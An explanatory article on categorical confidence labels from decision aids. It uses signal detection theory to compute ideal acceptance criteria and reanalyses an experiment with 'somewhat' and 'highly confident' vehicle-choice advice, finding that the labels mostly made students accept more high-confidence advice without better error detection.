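# Categorical confidence cues from decision aids: effects on hits, correct rejections and the detection of wrong advice

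## How decision aids state their confidence, and how the results are scored

A decision aid is a system that recommends a choice to a person, who accepts or rejects it. People use these aids in defence, aviation, healthcare, manufacturing and cybersecurity, and the aids are sometimes wrong. Some aids show a confidence cue with each recommendation, which is a display of how likely the recommendation is to be right. A categorical cue has a few named levels, such as "somewhat confident" and "highly confident".

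Designers add confidence cues in the hope that people will check doubtful advice more closely and catch more of the errors. The cues might instead only lead people to accept more advice when the stated confidence is high and less when it is low, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The most direct experiment so far, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), found this kind of shift. Students given a two-level cue rejected more wrong advice at the lower level but also more right advice, with no measurable net gain over students who had no cue. Most experiments on the question predate 2025, and the newer ones mainly concern advice from AI models.

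### Confidence, reliability and transparency

An aid's reliability is the share of its recommendations that are correct over many trials. An experimenter can state it once, before the task begins. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had participants judge whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, and told them that the aid was correct 93% of the time. This figure helps people decide how much to rely on the aid overall, but it doesn't help them identify which recommendations are wrong, because it is the same on every trial.

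A confidence cue changes from trial to trial. In the same experiment, the aid's judgment came with a rating, so a participant might see "Orange 2.14" before the image appeared. According to the instructions, a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

Transparency is the display of the reasoning behind a piece of advice, though some researchers use the term more broadly to include statements of uncertainty. The aid that Tatasciore and colleagues used recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Its fuller display showed how it had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and ease of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered, so a participant could find the factor the aid had missed. A label such as "somewhat confident" indicates how likely an error is, but not where it is. A third kind of message, such as a warning that fog may affect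 a vehicle's speed, concerns one of the aid's inputs and does not indicate how likely the final advice is to be right.

### The forms of a confidence cue

Experimenters have put the same information to people in several ways.

| Form | Example | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "highly confident" | Where the designer drew the line between levels |
| Percentage | 97.5% confident | What a percentage means |
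| Likelihood ratio | 39:1 | How to turn odds into a probability |
| Raw rating | 1.22 | How the aid's ratings relate to its errors |
| Alarm levels | "ok", "potentially too high", "too high" | How often each level proves correct |

The percentage, the ratio and the rating in the table can all express the same confidence. For the aid in the dot experiment, a rating of x amounts to a likelihood ratio of e³ˣ. A rating of 1.22 therefore means odds of about 39 to 1, or a probability of 97.5%, if orange and blue images are equally common. Participants could not have known this, because Bartlett and McCarley did not tell them how the ratings were distributed. A follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), compared raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions, the last with and without a visual display.

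A binary alarm is either on or off, while a graded alarm has three or more levels of likelihood. Each level of a graded alarm conveys both a judgment, such as that the pressure is too high, and the confidence in that judgment.

Bhatt, Antoran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that ordered categories take less effort to understand than numerical estimates, especially for people who are weak with numbers. In a 2010 survey they cite, 20% of German and US participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the largest risk of disease.

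Readers may not know what probabilities the words stand for. The official guideline for climate reports reserved "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public read it as about 60%. Bhatt and colleagues therefore advise giving words and numbers together where possible. Tatasciore and colleagues gave the numbers only during training, where participants learned that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The screen showed only the words. People without that training may read the same words quite differently.

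A confidence cue of any form is well calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often the advice is right at that confidence. For example, advice marked 60% should be right on 60 of every 100 trials. A well-calibrated cue can still be useless for telling good advice from bad. An aid that is right three times in four would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every recommendation "75% confident", but right and wrong advice would then carry the same cue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats how well confidence distinguishes right from wrong advice as a separate property, metacognitive sensitivity. It uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI with higher metacognitive sensitivity can sometimes lead people to better decisions than a more accurate AI with lower sensitivity.

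### Scoring acceptance and rejection

Advice is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The invented counts below are for an aid that is right on 150 of 200 trials.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (150 trials) | Hit: 135 | Miss: 15 |
| Advice wrong (50 trials) | False alarm: 15 | Correct rejection: 35 |

A hit here means accepting right advice, and a correct rejection means rejecting wrong advice. Automation research calls accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting right advice "disuse". Studies of AI advice mostly call these errors "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses these terms.

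Each rate uses one row of the table. The hit rate is 135 out of 150, or 90%. The false alarm rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%, which leaves a correct rejection rate of 70%.

Signal detection theory turns these rates into two scores. The theory assumes that on each trial a person has some amount of evidence that the advice is right, and accepts the advice when the evidence passes a threshold. Right advice tends to produce more evidence than wrong advice, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between them in units of their spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) puts it. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the formulas are:

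d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. In the example z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is −0.52. That makes d′ about 1.81 and c about −0.38. A d′ of 0 would mean that the person could not tell right advice from wrong at all. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance, a positive c a leaning towards rejection. (In the accepted manuscript of their 2017 paper, Bartlett and McCarley first print the formula for c with a minus sign between the two z terms. That is a slip, since c would then just be −½ d′.)

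The formulas fail at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers adjust these rates slightly. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials in that row.

### Why more correct rejections need not mean better detection

If the correct rejection rate rises from 70% to 90% after an experimenter adds a cue, people seem to have become better at spotting errors. The next table compares several imaginary people using the same aid on a two-option task, where rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

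| Person | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards accepting | 90% | 70% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 170 |
| Leans towards rejecting | 70% | 90% | 1.81 | +0.38 | 150 |
| Rejects nine in ten at random | 10% | 90% | 0 | +1.28 | 60 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | none | extreme | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | none | extreme | 150 |

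The person in the second row is warier than in the top row, but no more skilled. They catch 10 more errors but also reject 30 more good recommendations. Someone who rejects nine recommendations in ten without looking at them has the same 90% correct rejection rate with no ability to detect errors, and rejecting everything gives 100%.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. The wary person and the one who accepts everything both make 150 right decisions, but only the wary one tells good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis likewise object that neither accuracy nor simple agreement with the AI shows whether people relied on the right advice. Of the 22 studies in their review, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. If a study reports only one of these errors, readers cannot know whether people got better at telling good advice from bad or just became more or less willing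 to accept advice.

### What counts as the signal

The scoring described so far treats correct advice as the signal. Many experiments instead treat an event in the world as the signal, such as a machine fault or a target on a screen. A hit then means reporting an event that is present, and a correct rejection means reporting no event when there is none. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out the four outcomes in this traditional way.

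In the dot experiment, the signal was a mostly orange image, though blue would have worked as well. With the aid's help, participants in the first experiment called 90% of the orange images orange (a hit rate of 0.90) and 10% of the blue images orange (a false alarm rate of 0.10). The hit rate is not the share of correct advice that they accepted.

The two kinds of score can differ greatly. In an extreme case, an aid judges 100 orange and 100 blue images, getting 90 of each right, and a person accepts every judgment without looking at the images.

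| Signal | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orange image | 90% | 90% | d′ = 2.56 |
| Right advice | 100% | 0% | No discrimination |

The person's behaviour is identical in both rows, and the 2.56 comes entirely from the aid. d′ measures the person and the aid working together when the signal is an event, which is why *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls it "effective d′". When the signal is right advice, d′ measures what the person adds by choosing which advice to take. The meaning of the criterion also changes. In the dot task, a negative c means that the person leans towards answering "orange", whatever the aid has recommended.

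Some papers treat wrong advice as the signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes oversight as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) scores people on finding errors in AI output and counts leaving correct content alone as part of the skill. Results are easy to convert to this scoring, since what was a correct rejection becomes a hit, d′ stays the same, and c changes sign.

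Even among studies that treat right advice as the signal, the hit rate depends on which trials are counted. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets and counted only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. The 34% hit rate is far below the 90% in the invented example, but it excludes right advice that people already agreed with. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, made up of 21% in which people first disagreed with it and 56% in which they agreed. If we assume, as Berger and colleagues do, that people keep an answer the AI shares, the 56% also count as hits and the hit rate rises to about 82%.

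### Separate scores for each level of confidence

When a cue has two confidence levels, a person can set a different criterion for each, a strategy called the contingent cutoff or contingent criterion. The person demands less evidence before accepting "highly confident" advice than before accepting "somewhat confident" advice. The ideal gap between the criteria depends on how often the advice is right at each level. When the same strategy is used in detection tasks, the criterion depends on the aid's judgment itself, so a person needs less evidence to report an event after the aid reports one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* uses the size of the gap to measure how much weight people give the aid.

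Sensitivity can also have a separate value for each confidence level. Within-level sensitivity is d′ for the trials at one level, such as those marked "somewhat confident", and pooled sensitivity is d′ for all trials together. A good cue can raise pooled sensitivity without changing within-level sensitivity, because the cue itself carries information about which advice is right. A person who accepts more advice at the higher level uses that information without examining any single recommendation more closely.

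## What signal detection theory predicts

Signal detection theory gives the ideal distance between a person's criteria for "somewhat confident" and "highly confident" advice. From this distance, we can calculate the most that a cue can help a person of a given skill. Hits and correct rejections again refer to right and wrong advice, not to events in the world.

### The contingent cutoff model

Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent cutoff model in 1985 for people who work with a computer that reports whether a signal is present. Bartlett and McCarley call it the standard account of how people use yes-or-no aids, and it extends easily to confidence cues.

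The best criterion follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, given the cue, before the person examines the case. The odds that the advice is right are then p/(1 − p). Let x be the person's own evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, evidence of x multiplies the odds by e^(d′x). Someone who wants as many right decisions as possible should accept whenever the resulting odds are better than even:

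p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to the 2025 experiment *Leaving money on the table*, gives the same formula for detection tasks, where p is the probability, given the aid's report, that the event is present. The formula assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad.

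The criterion fixes both rates:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

correct rejection rate = Φ(d′/2 + c)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion. When confidence is lower, p is lower, so c* is higher. A higher c lowers the hit rate and raises the correct rejection rate. Even a perfect user would therefore reject more right advice and more wrong advice at the lower confidence level. A drop in hits alongside a rise in correct rejections does not show that people have misused the cue.

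Because d′ is in the denominator, people with strong evidence of their own should move their criterion less. For labels that mean 90% and 60%, the two ideal criteria are 1.79 apart if d′ is 1 and 0.90 apart if d′ is 2.

### An ideal user of 90% and 60% labels

Suppose an aid is right on 150 of 200 trials. It labels half of its advice "90%" and half "60%", and both labels are accurate. The advice labelled "90%" is then right 90 times and wrong 10 times, and the advice labelled "60%" is right 60 times and wrong 40 times. Tatasciore and colleagues used these proportions. Suppose also that the user has a d′ of 2 at both confidence levels.

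Without labels, p is 0.75 on every trial and c* = ln(1/3)/2 = −0.55. With labels, c* = ln(1/9)/2 = −1.10 for the 90% advice and ln(2/3)/2 = −0.20 for the 60% advice. All three values are negative, so the ideal user always leans towards accepting the advice, but much less strongly when it is labelled 60%. The formulas for the two rates then give these expected counts.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
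|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, all trials | 140.9 of 150 | 33.7 of 50 | 174.6 of 200 |
| Labels, 90% trials | 88.4 of 90 | 4.6 of 10 | 93.0 of 100 |
| Labels, 60% trials | 53.1 of 60 | 31.5 of 40 | 84.6 of 100 |
| Labels, all trials | 141.5 of 150 | 36.1 of 50 | 177.6 of 200 |

Accuracy rises from 87.3% to 88.8%. The hit rate barely changes, from 0.939 to 0.943, while the correct rejection rate rises from 0.67 to 0.72. Pooled d′ rises from 2.00 to 2.17, although d′ within each level is still exactly 2.

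The improvement in correct rejections comes entirely from the 60% trials. On the 90% trials, the ideal user catches fewer errors than before, 46% instead of 67%. This is the right policy when errors at that level are rare and all mistakes are equally bad, but it means that even an ideal user misses more than half of the errors marked "highly confident".

The gain is small because a label changes a person's answer only when their evidence lies between the criterion they would have used without the label and the one they use with it. That happens on about 14 of the 200 trials. On average, the new answer is right on 8.4 of them and wrong on 5.4.

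A user doesn't have to place the criteria exactly. If this user set them at −0.87 and −0.43, half as far apart as the ideal, accuracy would still rise by 1.1 of the possible 1.5 points. People in detection experiments usually shift their criteria less than the ideal. Shifting too far is more harmful. With criteria twice as far apart as the ideal, accuracy falls back to 87.3%, the same as without labels. A user who accepted everything marked 90% and rejected everything marked 60% would make 130 right decisions, or 65%, which is worse than accepting everything.

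Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found a similar range for binary alarms. They varied the gap between a person's two criteria as a multiple of the ideal gap. For each combination of human and aid, the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone only within a limited range of gaps. This range was widest when the person and the aid were about equally sensitive.

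### How the gain depends on the user and the labels

A user with no evidence of their own gains nothing from the 90% and 60% labels. Both labels mean that the advice is more likely right than wrong, so the best policy is to accept all of it, and accuracy is 75% with or without the labels.

Labels can improve accuracy far more if one of them marks advice that is usually wrong. In a flight-simulator experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and only 25% of low-confidence trials. If an aid with these accuracy rates used the two labels equally often, it would be right 57% of the time overall. In a task with two options, a user with no other evidence could accept the high-confidence advice, reject the low-confidence advice and be right 82% of the time.

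The next table gives the accuracy of ideal users with different levels of skill.

| User's d′ | No labels (aid 75% right) | 90% and 60% labels | Gain | No labels (aid 57% right) | 89% and 25% labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 | 57.0% | 82.0% | 25.0 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 80.3% | 2.6 | 69.8% | 83.5% | 13.6 |
| 2 | 87.3% | 88.8% | 1.5 | 84.4% | 89.9% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 0.6 | 93.4% | 95.4% | 2.0 |

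The gain from the 90% and 60% labels is largest for users of moderate skill. A user without evidence can't act on the difference between the labels, and a highly skilled user hardly needs it. The gain from the 89% and 25% labels is largest for the least skilled users, because the lower label alone is enough to reverse a decision. Two experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about confidence cues even if people use the cues equally well in both.

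The 50% mark applies only to tasks with two options. With more options, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* covers this case with a switch-point rule, under which the person should follow the AI when its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is at least as high as their own. Someone guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so they should accept advice that is right only 30% of the time. In that model, a very weak user should always defer to the AI, and the AI's stated confidence then adds nothing to their accuracy.

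Finer cues can carry more information than two labels, but signal detection theory also limits how much they can help. The aid in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task had a d′ of 3. If a user with a d′ of 2 saw only its verdict, "orange" or "blue", and used it ideally, the two together would reach a d′ of about 3.27 for telling the colours apart, or 94.9% accuracy with equal numbers of each. With the aid's full numerical rating, the ceiling is the square root of 2² + 3², or 3.61, which corresponds to 96.4%. This assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. Even a perfectly used rating would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy possible with the verdict alone, and a two-level cue would add less.

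### Two routes to a gain

In the calculations so far, users examine every recommendation equally well and only move the criterion. A cue could also help by changing how they examine the advice. If a "somewhat confident" label made them recheck the fuel figures or look longer at an image, they would have better evidence on those trials, and within-level d′ would rise.

Tatasciore and colleagues draw this prediction from theories of supervisory monitoring, which hold that people look at information more closely when they expect it to be worth more. The aid is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, so low confidence should raise the expected value of checking. Older research on alarms offers some support. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people's sensitivity seemed to differ depending on whether an alert was present, possibly because they paid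 more attention after an alert.

The two routes produce different patterns in the data. The table uses the same aid and labels as before, with four imaginary users who all start with a d′ of 2. The third checks 60% advice closely enough to reach a d′ of 2.5 on those trials. The fourth accepts half of the 90% advice without checking it and otherwise ignores the labels.

| User | Hits, 90% trials | Correct rejections, 90% trials | Hits, 60% trials | Correct rejections, 60% trials | d′ at 90% | d′ at 60% | Pooled d′ | Accuracy |
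|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the labels | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 87.3% |
| Sets ideal criteria | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 88.8% |
| Sets ideal criteria and checks 60% advice more closely | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 91.4% |
| Accepts half of the 90% advice unchecked | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 87.0% |

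A better-placed criterion raises only pooled d′. Closer checking also raises d′ at the lower level, so the person gives up fewer hits there while catching more errors. The user who skips checks has almost the same pooled d′ as the one who ignores the labels, and they differ only in the separate score for the 90% trials. Skipped checks are easy to mistake for a deliberate shift of criterion if only hits and correct rejections are examined, since both raise hits and lower correct rejections at the higher level. Similarly, Bartlett and McCarley point out that with binary aids, any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will shift their measured criterion, so a shift doesn't prove that they follow the contingent cutoff model.

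To show that confidence labels make people check more closely, an experimenter needs a comparison group that sees the same trials without the labels. Otherwise, a higher d′ on low-confidence trials could just mean that those trials were easier for people to judge. If the label improves checking, d′ on the same "60%" trials should be higher in the group that sees it.

Longer decision times after a low-confidence cue are weaker evidence of closer checking. People may be examining the advice, but they may also take longer because the choice is more finely balanced. Differences in d′ can also arise without any change in how well people check. If the evidence for right advice is more or less variable than the evidence for wrong advice, moving the criterion can change the measured d′.

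The routes need different amounts of data. Pooled d′ had a standard deviation of about 0.9 among the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. With that much variation, a comparison of two separate groups would need more than 400 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting the ideal user's gain of 0.17. An experiment with 60 or 70 people per group could easily miss it. A within-level difference of 0.5 would be easier to detect, but each person sees few errors from an aid that is right 90% of the time. If a person sees 10 wrong recommendations at the higher level, rejecting one more raises their correct rejection rate by 10 percentage points.

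The two routes can also work against each other. A person with limited time might check 60% advice more closely by checking 90% advice less. If d′ rose to 2.5 at the lower level and fell to 1.5 at the higher one, accuracy with ideal criteria would be a little over 90%, higher than if effort were spread evenly. But the person would catch only 24% of the errors in advice marked 90%. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss this loss.

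### When the aid and the person find the same cases hard

The worked example assumes that people judge low-confidence advice as accurately as high-confidence advice. In practice, an aid's confidence may be low because an image is blurred or a question is obscure, which also makes the judgment harder for people. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the confidence labels at random, separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

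Shared difficulty can remove most of the benefit from a better-placed criterion. The next table compares users whose d′ differs between the two levels. It assumes that, without labels, they can't tell hard cases from easy ones and use the best single criterion for all cases.

| d′ on 90% trials | d′ on 60% trials | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 87.3% | 88.8% | 1.5 |
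| 3 | 1 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 87.4% | 91.8% | 4.4 |

This follows from the formula for c*. The ideal criterion is nearer to zero when the aid's confidence is low, but further from zero when the user's evidence is weak, because a user who can see little should rely more on the odds. When the same cases are hard for both the user and the aid, the two effects nearly cancel. The ideal criteria are then −0.73 for the 90% advice and −0.41 for the 60% advice, and a single criterion of −0.55 does almost as well. When the user is strong on exactly the cases where the aid's confidence is low, the ideal criteria are −2.20 and −0.14. The user should then accept nearly all of the 90% advice and judge the 60% advice mainly on their own evidence.

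The gain can shrink to zero if people already notice which cases are hard. Someone who sees that an image is blurred, and knows that the aid is right on only 60% of blurred images, learns nothing from a label that appears on exactly those images.

Recent studies of AI models suggest that questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. On the 191 questions where the model's confidence was lowest, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Across the main test set, they scored 43.5% individually and 49.9% by majority vote. The comparison is rough, because a larger share of the low-confidence questions came from a benchmark on which people did badly anyway. The model scored 37.7%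 on the low-confidence questions, still ahead of unaided people.

People's errors also overlap with the AI's, although this evidence is less direct because it doesn't involve the AI's stated confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of a model on a set of AI safety judgments (0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones). The correlation between two AI models was 0.60. People and models had similar accuracy, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy above 78%. People could therefore still have corrected many of the model's errors if they had known which answers were wrong.

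Using an AI's advice is also harder when the user doesn't know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) model a person who combines their own estimate of some quantity with an AI's. If the person knows exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, they can benefit from any new information in the AI's estimate. If they know only that the AI's estimate has some minimum relation to the truth, they need a rule for combining the two that helps however good the AI turns out to be.

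Such a rule always exists when the human and AI errors are unrelated or negatively correlated. With positively correlated errors, it exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimate that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person, before the person can safely rely on the AI at all. In forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors. Asking the AI to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Their model has no confidence labels, but it describes the position of someone who sees "highly confident" without knowing how often such advice is right.

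Closer checking also helps less when the cases that are hard for the aid are hard for people too. A low-confidence label can still prompt people to look again, but a second look helps only if the case contains something they can find. They may catch a misread fuel gauge this way, for example, but gain nothing from spending more time on a hopelessly blurred image.

Checking an aid's advice takes time and effort, which d′ and accuracy don't measure. Meyer and Kuchar also point out that an aid that adds little accuracy may still be worth having if it saves effort.

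### When accepting wrong advice costs more

In many settings the two mistakes are not equally bad. Rejecting a sound recommendation may cost a few minutes, while accepting a faulty one may cost an aircraft. Signal detection theory handles this with a payoff ratio, U, which is the loss from accepting wrong advice instead of rejecting it, divided by the loss from rejecting right advice instead of accepting it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* gives the general form with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes. Applied to advice, the ideal criterion becomes:

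c* = (ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln U) / d′

If U is above 1, every criterion moves towards rejection by the same amount, so the distance between the criteria for two confidence levels does not change. In Meyer and Kuchar's detection example, a false report costs half as much as a missed event. The ideal criterion is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when the aid stays silent. With equal costs, all three would be higher by 0.69, and the gap between the alert and silence criteria would still be 1.63.

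Labels that are useless when both kinds of error are equally bad can become useful when one is worse. Suppose a user loses 3 units by accepting wrong advice and 1 by rejecting right advice, so that U is 3. Without further evidence, advice is then worth accepting only if it is right more than 75% of the time, since the break-even point is U/(1 + U). The 90% label is above that threshold and the 60% label is below it. Over the 200 trials in the worked example, a user without evidence would lose 150 units by either accepting or rejecting all the advice, but only 90 by accepting the 90% advice and rejecting the 60% advice. The labels help such a user whenever U is between 1.5 and 9. Outside that range, the best decision is the same for both labels.

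With the same costs, the ideal criteria for the user with a d′ of 2 are −0.55 for the 90% advice and +0.35 for the 60% advice. The expected loss falls from 47.6 units without labels to 41.3 with them. The user now catches 67% of the errors marked 90%, up from 46% when the costs were equal, but accepts only 74% of the correct advice marked 60%, down from 89%.

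## The direct test: "somewhat" and "highly" confident advice

The vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues found no net gain from confidence labels, but it was too small to rule out the slight gain that an ideal user would get. The labels mainly led students to accept more of the highly confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. They treated the somewhat confident advice almost the same way other students treated unlabelled advice.

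### The task and the labels

In the experiment, 131 undergraduates were randomly assigned to work with the labels (67 students) or without them (64). Each completed 200 missions in a session of about two hours, for course credit and a performance bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. On every mission, two uninhabited vehicles could reach a search area, and the student had 25 seconds to choose the better one. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and ease of discovery, whose weights changed between missions. A student could consider just one factor when the weights were 80%, 10% and 10%, but had to compare the vehicles on two when they were 45%, 45% and 10%. Up to three conditions along the route, such as rain, also raised or lowered the scores.

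The aid presented one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. On 25% of missions it recommended the worse vehicle, because it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or made several such errors. After each decision, students learned whether the aid's recommendation and their own choice had been correct. Students who saw the labels had learned the percentage for each one in training, so confusion about the words is unlikely to explain the results.

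Each student did 100 missions with a brief display of the aid's reasoning and 100 with a fuller one. Both sets had the same mix of advice.

| Label | Right advice | Wrong advice | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Because the labels were randomly assigned within this mix, mission difficulty doesn't explain differences between the two confidence levels. Random assignment also made the cue more helpful than it would be if the aid were less confident on hard missions.

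Before using the aid, students did 20 practice missions alone. They chose the better vehicle 84% of the time in the group without labels and 82% in the group with labels, so they were already more accurate than the aid.

### Which label changed behaviour

The table gives the average results. Students rated their workload after each mission on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Hits | Correct rejections | c | d′ | Seconds per correct decision | Workload |
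|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 88% | 73% | −0.31 | 1.99 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | −0.33 | 1.98 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Labels, "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | −0.53 | 1.80 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Labels, "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | −0.23 | 1.87 | 12.0 | 4.5 |

Tatasciore and colleagues compared the two confidence levels and found that every measure except d′ differed reliably between them. They concluded that students relied less on the aid when its confidence was lower.

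Most of the change came with the "highly confident" label. Compared with students who had no labels, students who saw it accepted right advice more often, by 3 percentage points, and caught errors less often, by 9 points. Students who saw "somewhat confident" caught 74% of the errors, against 73% without labels, and accepted 87% of the right advice, against 88%. Because the labels were random, the overall rates in the group without labels are a fair estimate of how people treat the missions at either level without a cue.

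The size of that 9-point drop is uncertain, because the published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points. The change in criterion after "highly confident" is clearer. It was 0.22 lower than without labels, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.32. After "somewhat confident" it was 0.08 higher, which is barely distinguishable from no change. The cue mainly made students less careful when confidence was high, whereas designers hope it will make them more careful when confidence is low.

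The next table converts these rates into right decisions. It assumes that students without labels had the same hit and correct rejection rates on both sets of missions, as random assignment implies.

| Missions | Right decisions without labels | Right decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 "highly confident" | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| 100 "somewhat confident" | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| All 200 | 168.5 | 170.1 |

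Rounding in the published averages could change the totals by about one mission. The small advantage of the group with labels comes entirely from the "highly confident" missions. On those missions, students with labels accepted about 2.7 more right recommendations than students without labels, and about 0.9 more wrong ones. The "somewhat confident" label, which marked most of the errors, brought no gain.

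### A shift of about a third of the ideal

Given the students' d′ at each level, the formula puts the ideal criterion at −0.22 for the 60% advice and −1.22 for the 90% advice. Their actual criterion for the 60% advice was −0.23, almost exactly right. For the 90% advice it was −0.53, less than half as far from zero as it should have been. The students therefore shifted their criterion by 0.30 between the two levels, when the ideal shift was 1.00.

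The students accepted 91% of the right advice marked "highly confident" and caught 64% of the errors. An ideal user with the same skill would have accepted 98% and caught only 37%. The students made the right decision on 88.3% of these missions, slightly less than the 90% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. On the "somewhat confident" missions, their own judgment raised accuracy from 60% to about 82%.

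The students seem to have adjusted too little to the higher probability. A greater fear of accepting wrong advice doesn't explain this pattern, because it should move both criteria by nearly the same amount. Their criterion for the 90% advice would be ideal if accepting wrong advice were about 3.5 times as bad as rejecting right advice, but their criterion for the 60% advice would be ideal if the two mistakes were about equally bad.

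The students' checks on "highly confident" advice would still be worthwhile in many real settings. Per 100 missions with this advice, they rejected 8.1 right recommendations and 6.4 wrong ones. Checking is therefore better than accepting everything if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Slower decisions without better detection

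Students took 1.7 seconds longer to make correct decisions when the aid was only somewhat confident, and they found those missions slightly more demanding. If they had used the extra time to check the advice more effectively, d′ should have been higher at that level, but it was only 0.07 higher. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to +0.20, which excludes the 0.5 increase in the earlier worked example of closer checking.

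This test is fairly precise because it compares each student's results at the two confidence levels. Its weakness is that each set of 100 missions had only five highly confident errors. After the adjustment for extreme rates, a student who caught all five is scored as catching 90%, while one who caught all 20 errors at the lower level is scored as catching 97.5%. The scores at the higher level are cruder, which could hide a real difference.

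Some of the extra time may not be due to checking. The published times cover only correct decisions, and about 36% of those were rejections of wrong advice at the lower level, compared with 7% at the higher level. If rejecting a plan takes longer than accepting it, perhaps because people first want to find the aid's mistake, the average will be longer at the lower level even if the label has no effect on checking. Rejections would have to take about six seconds longer than acceptances to explain the whole difference. The average decision takes only 11 seconds, so the mix of decisions probably explains only part of the difference.

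The fuller display should have made extra checking more useful. It had a bar graph for each factor, with a symbol above the bar for every condition the aid had taken into account. If the aid had missed the rain, the rain symbol was absent. Tatasciore and colleagues expected the aid's low confidence to direct students' attention to this display when errors were most likely.

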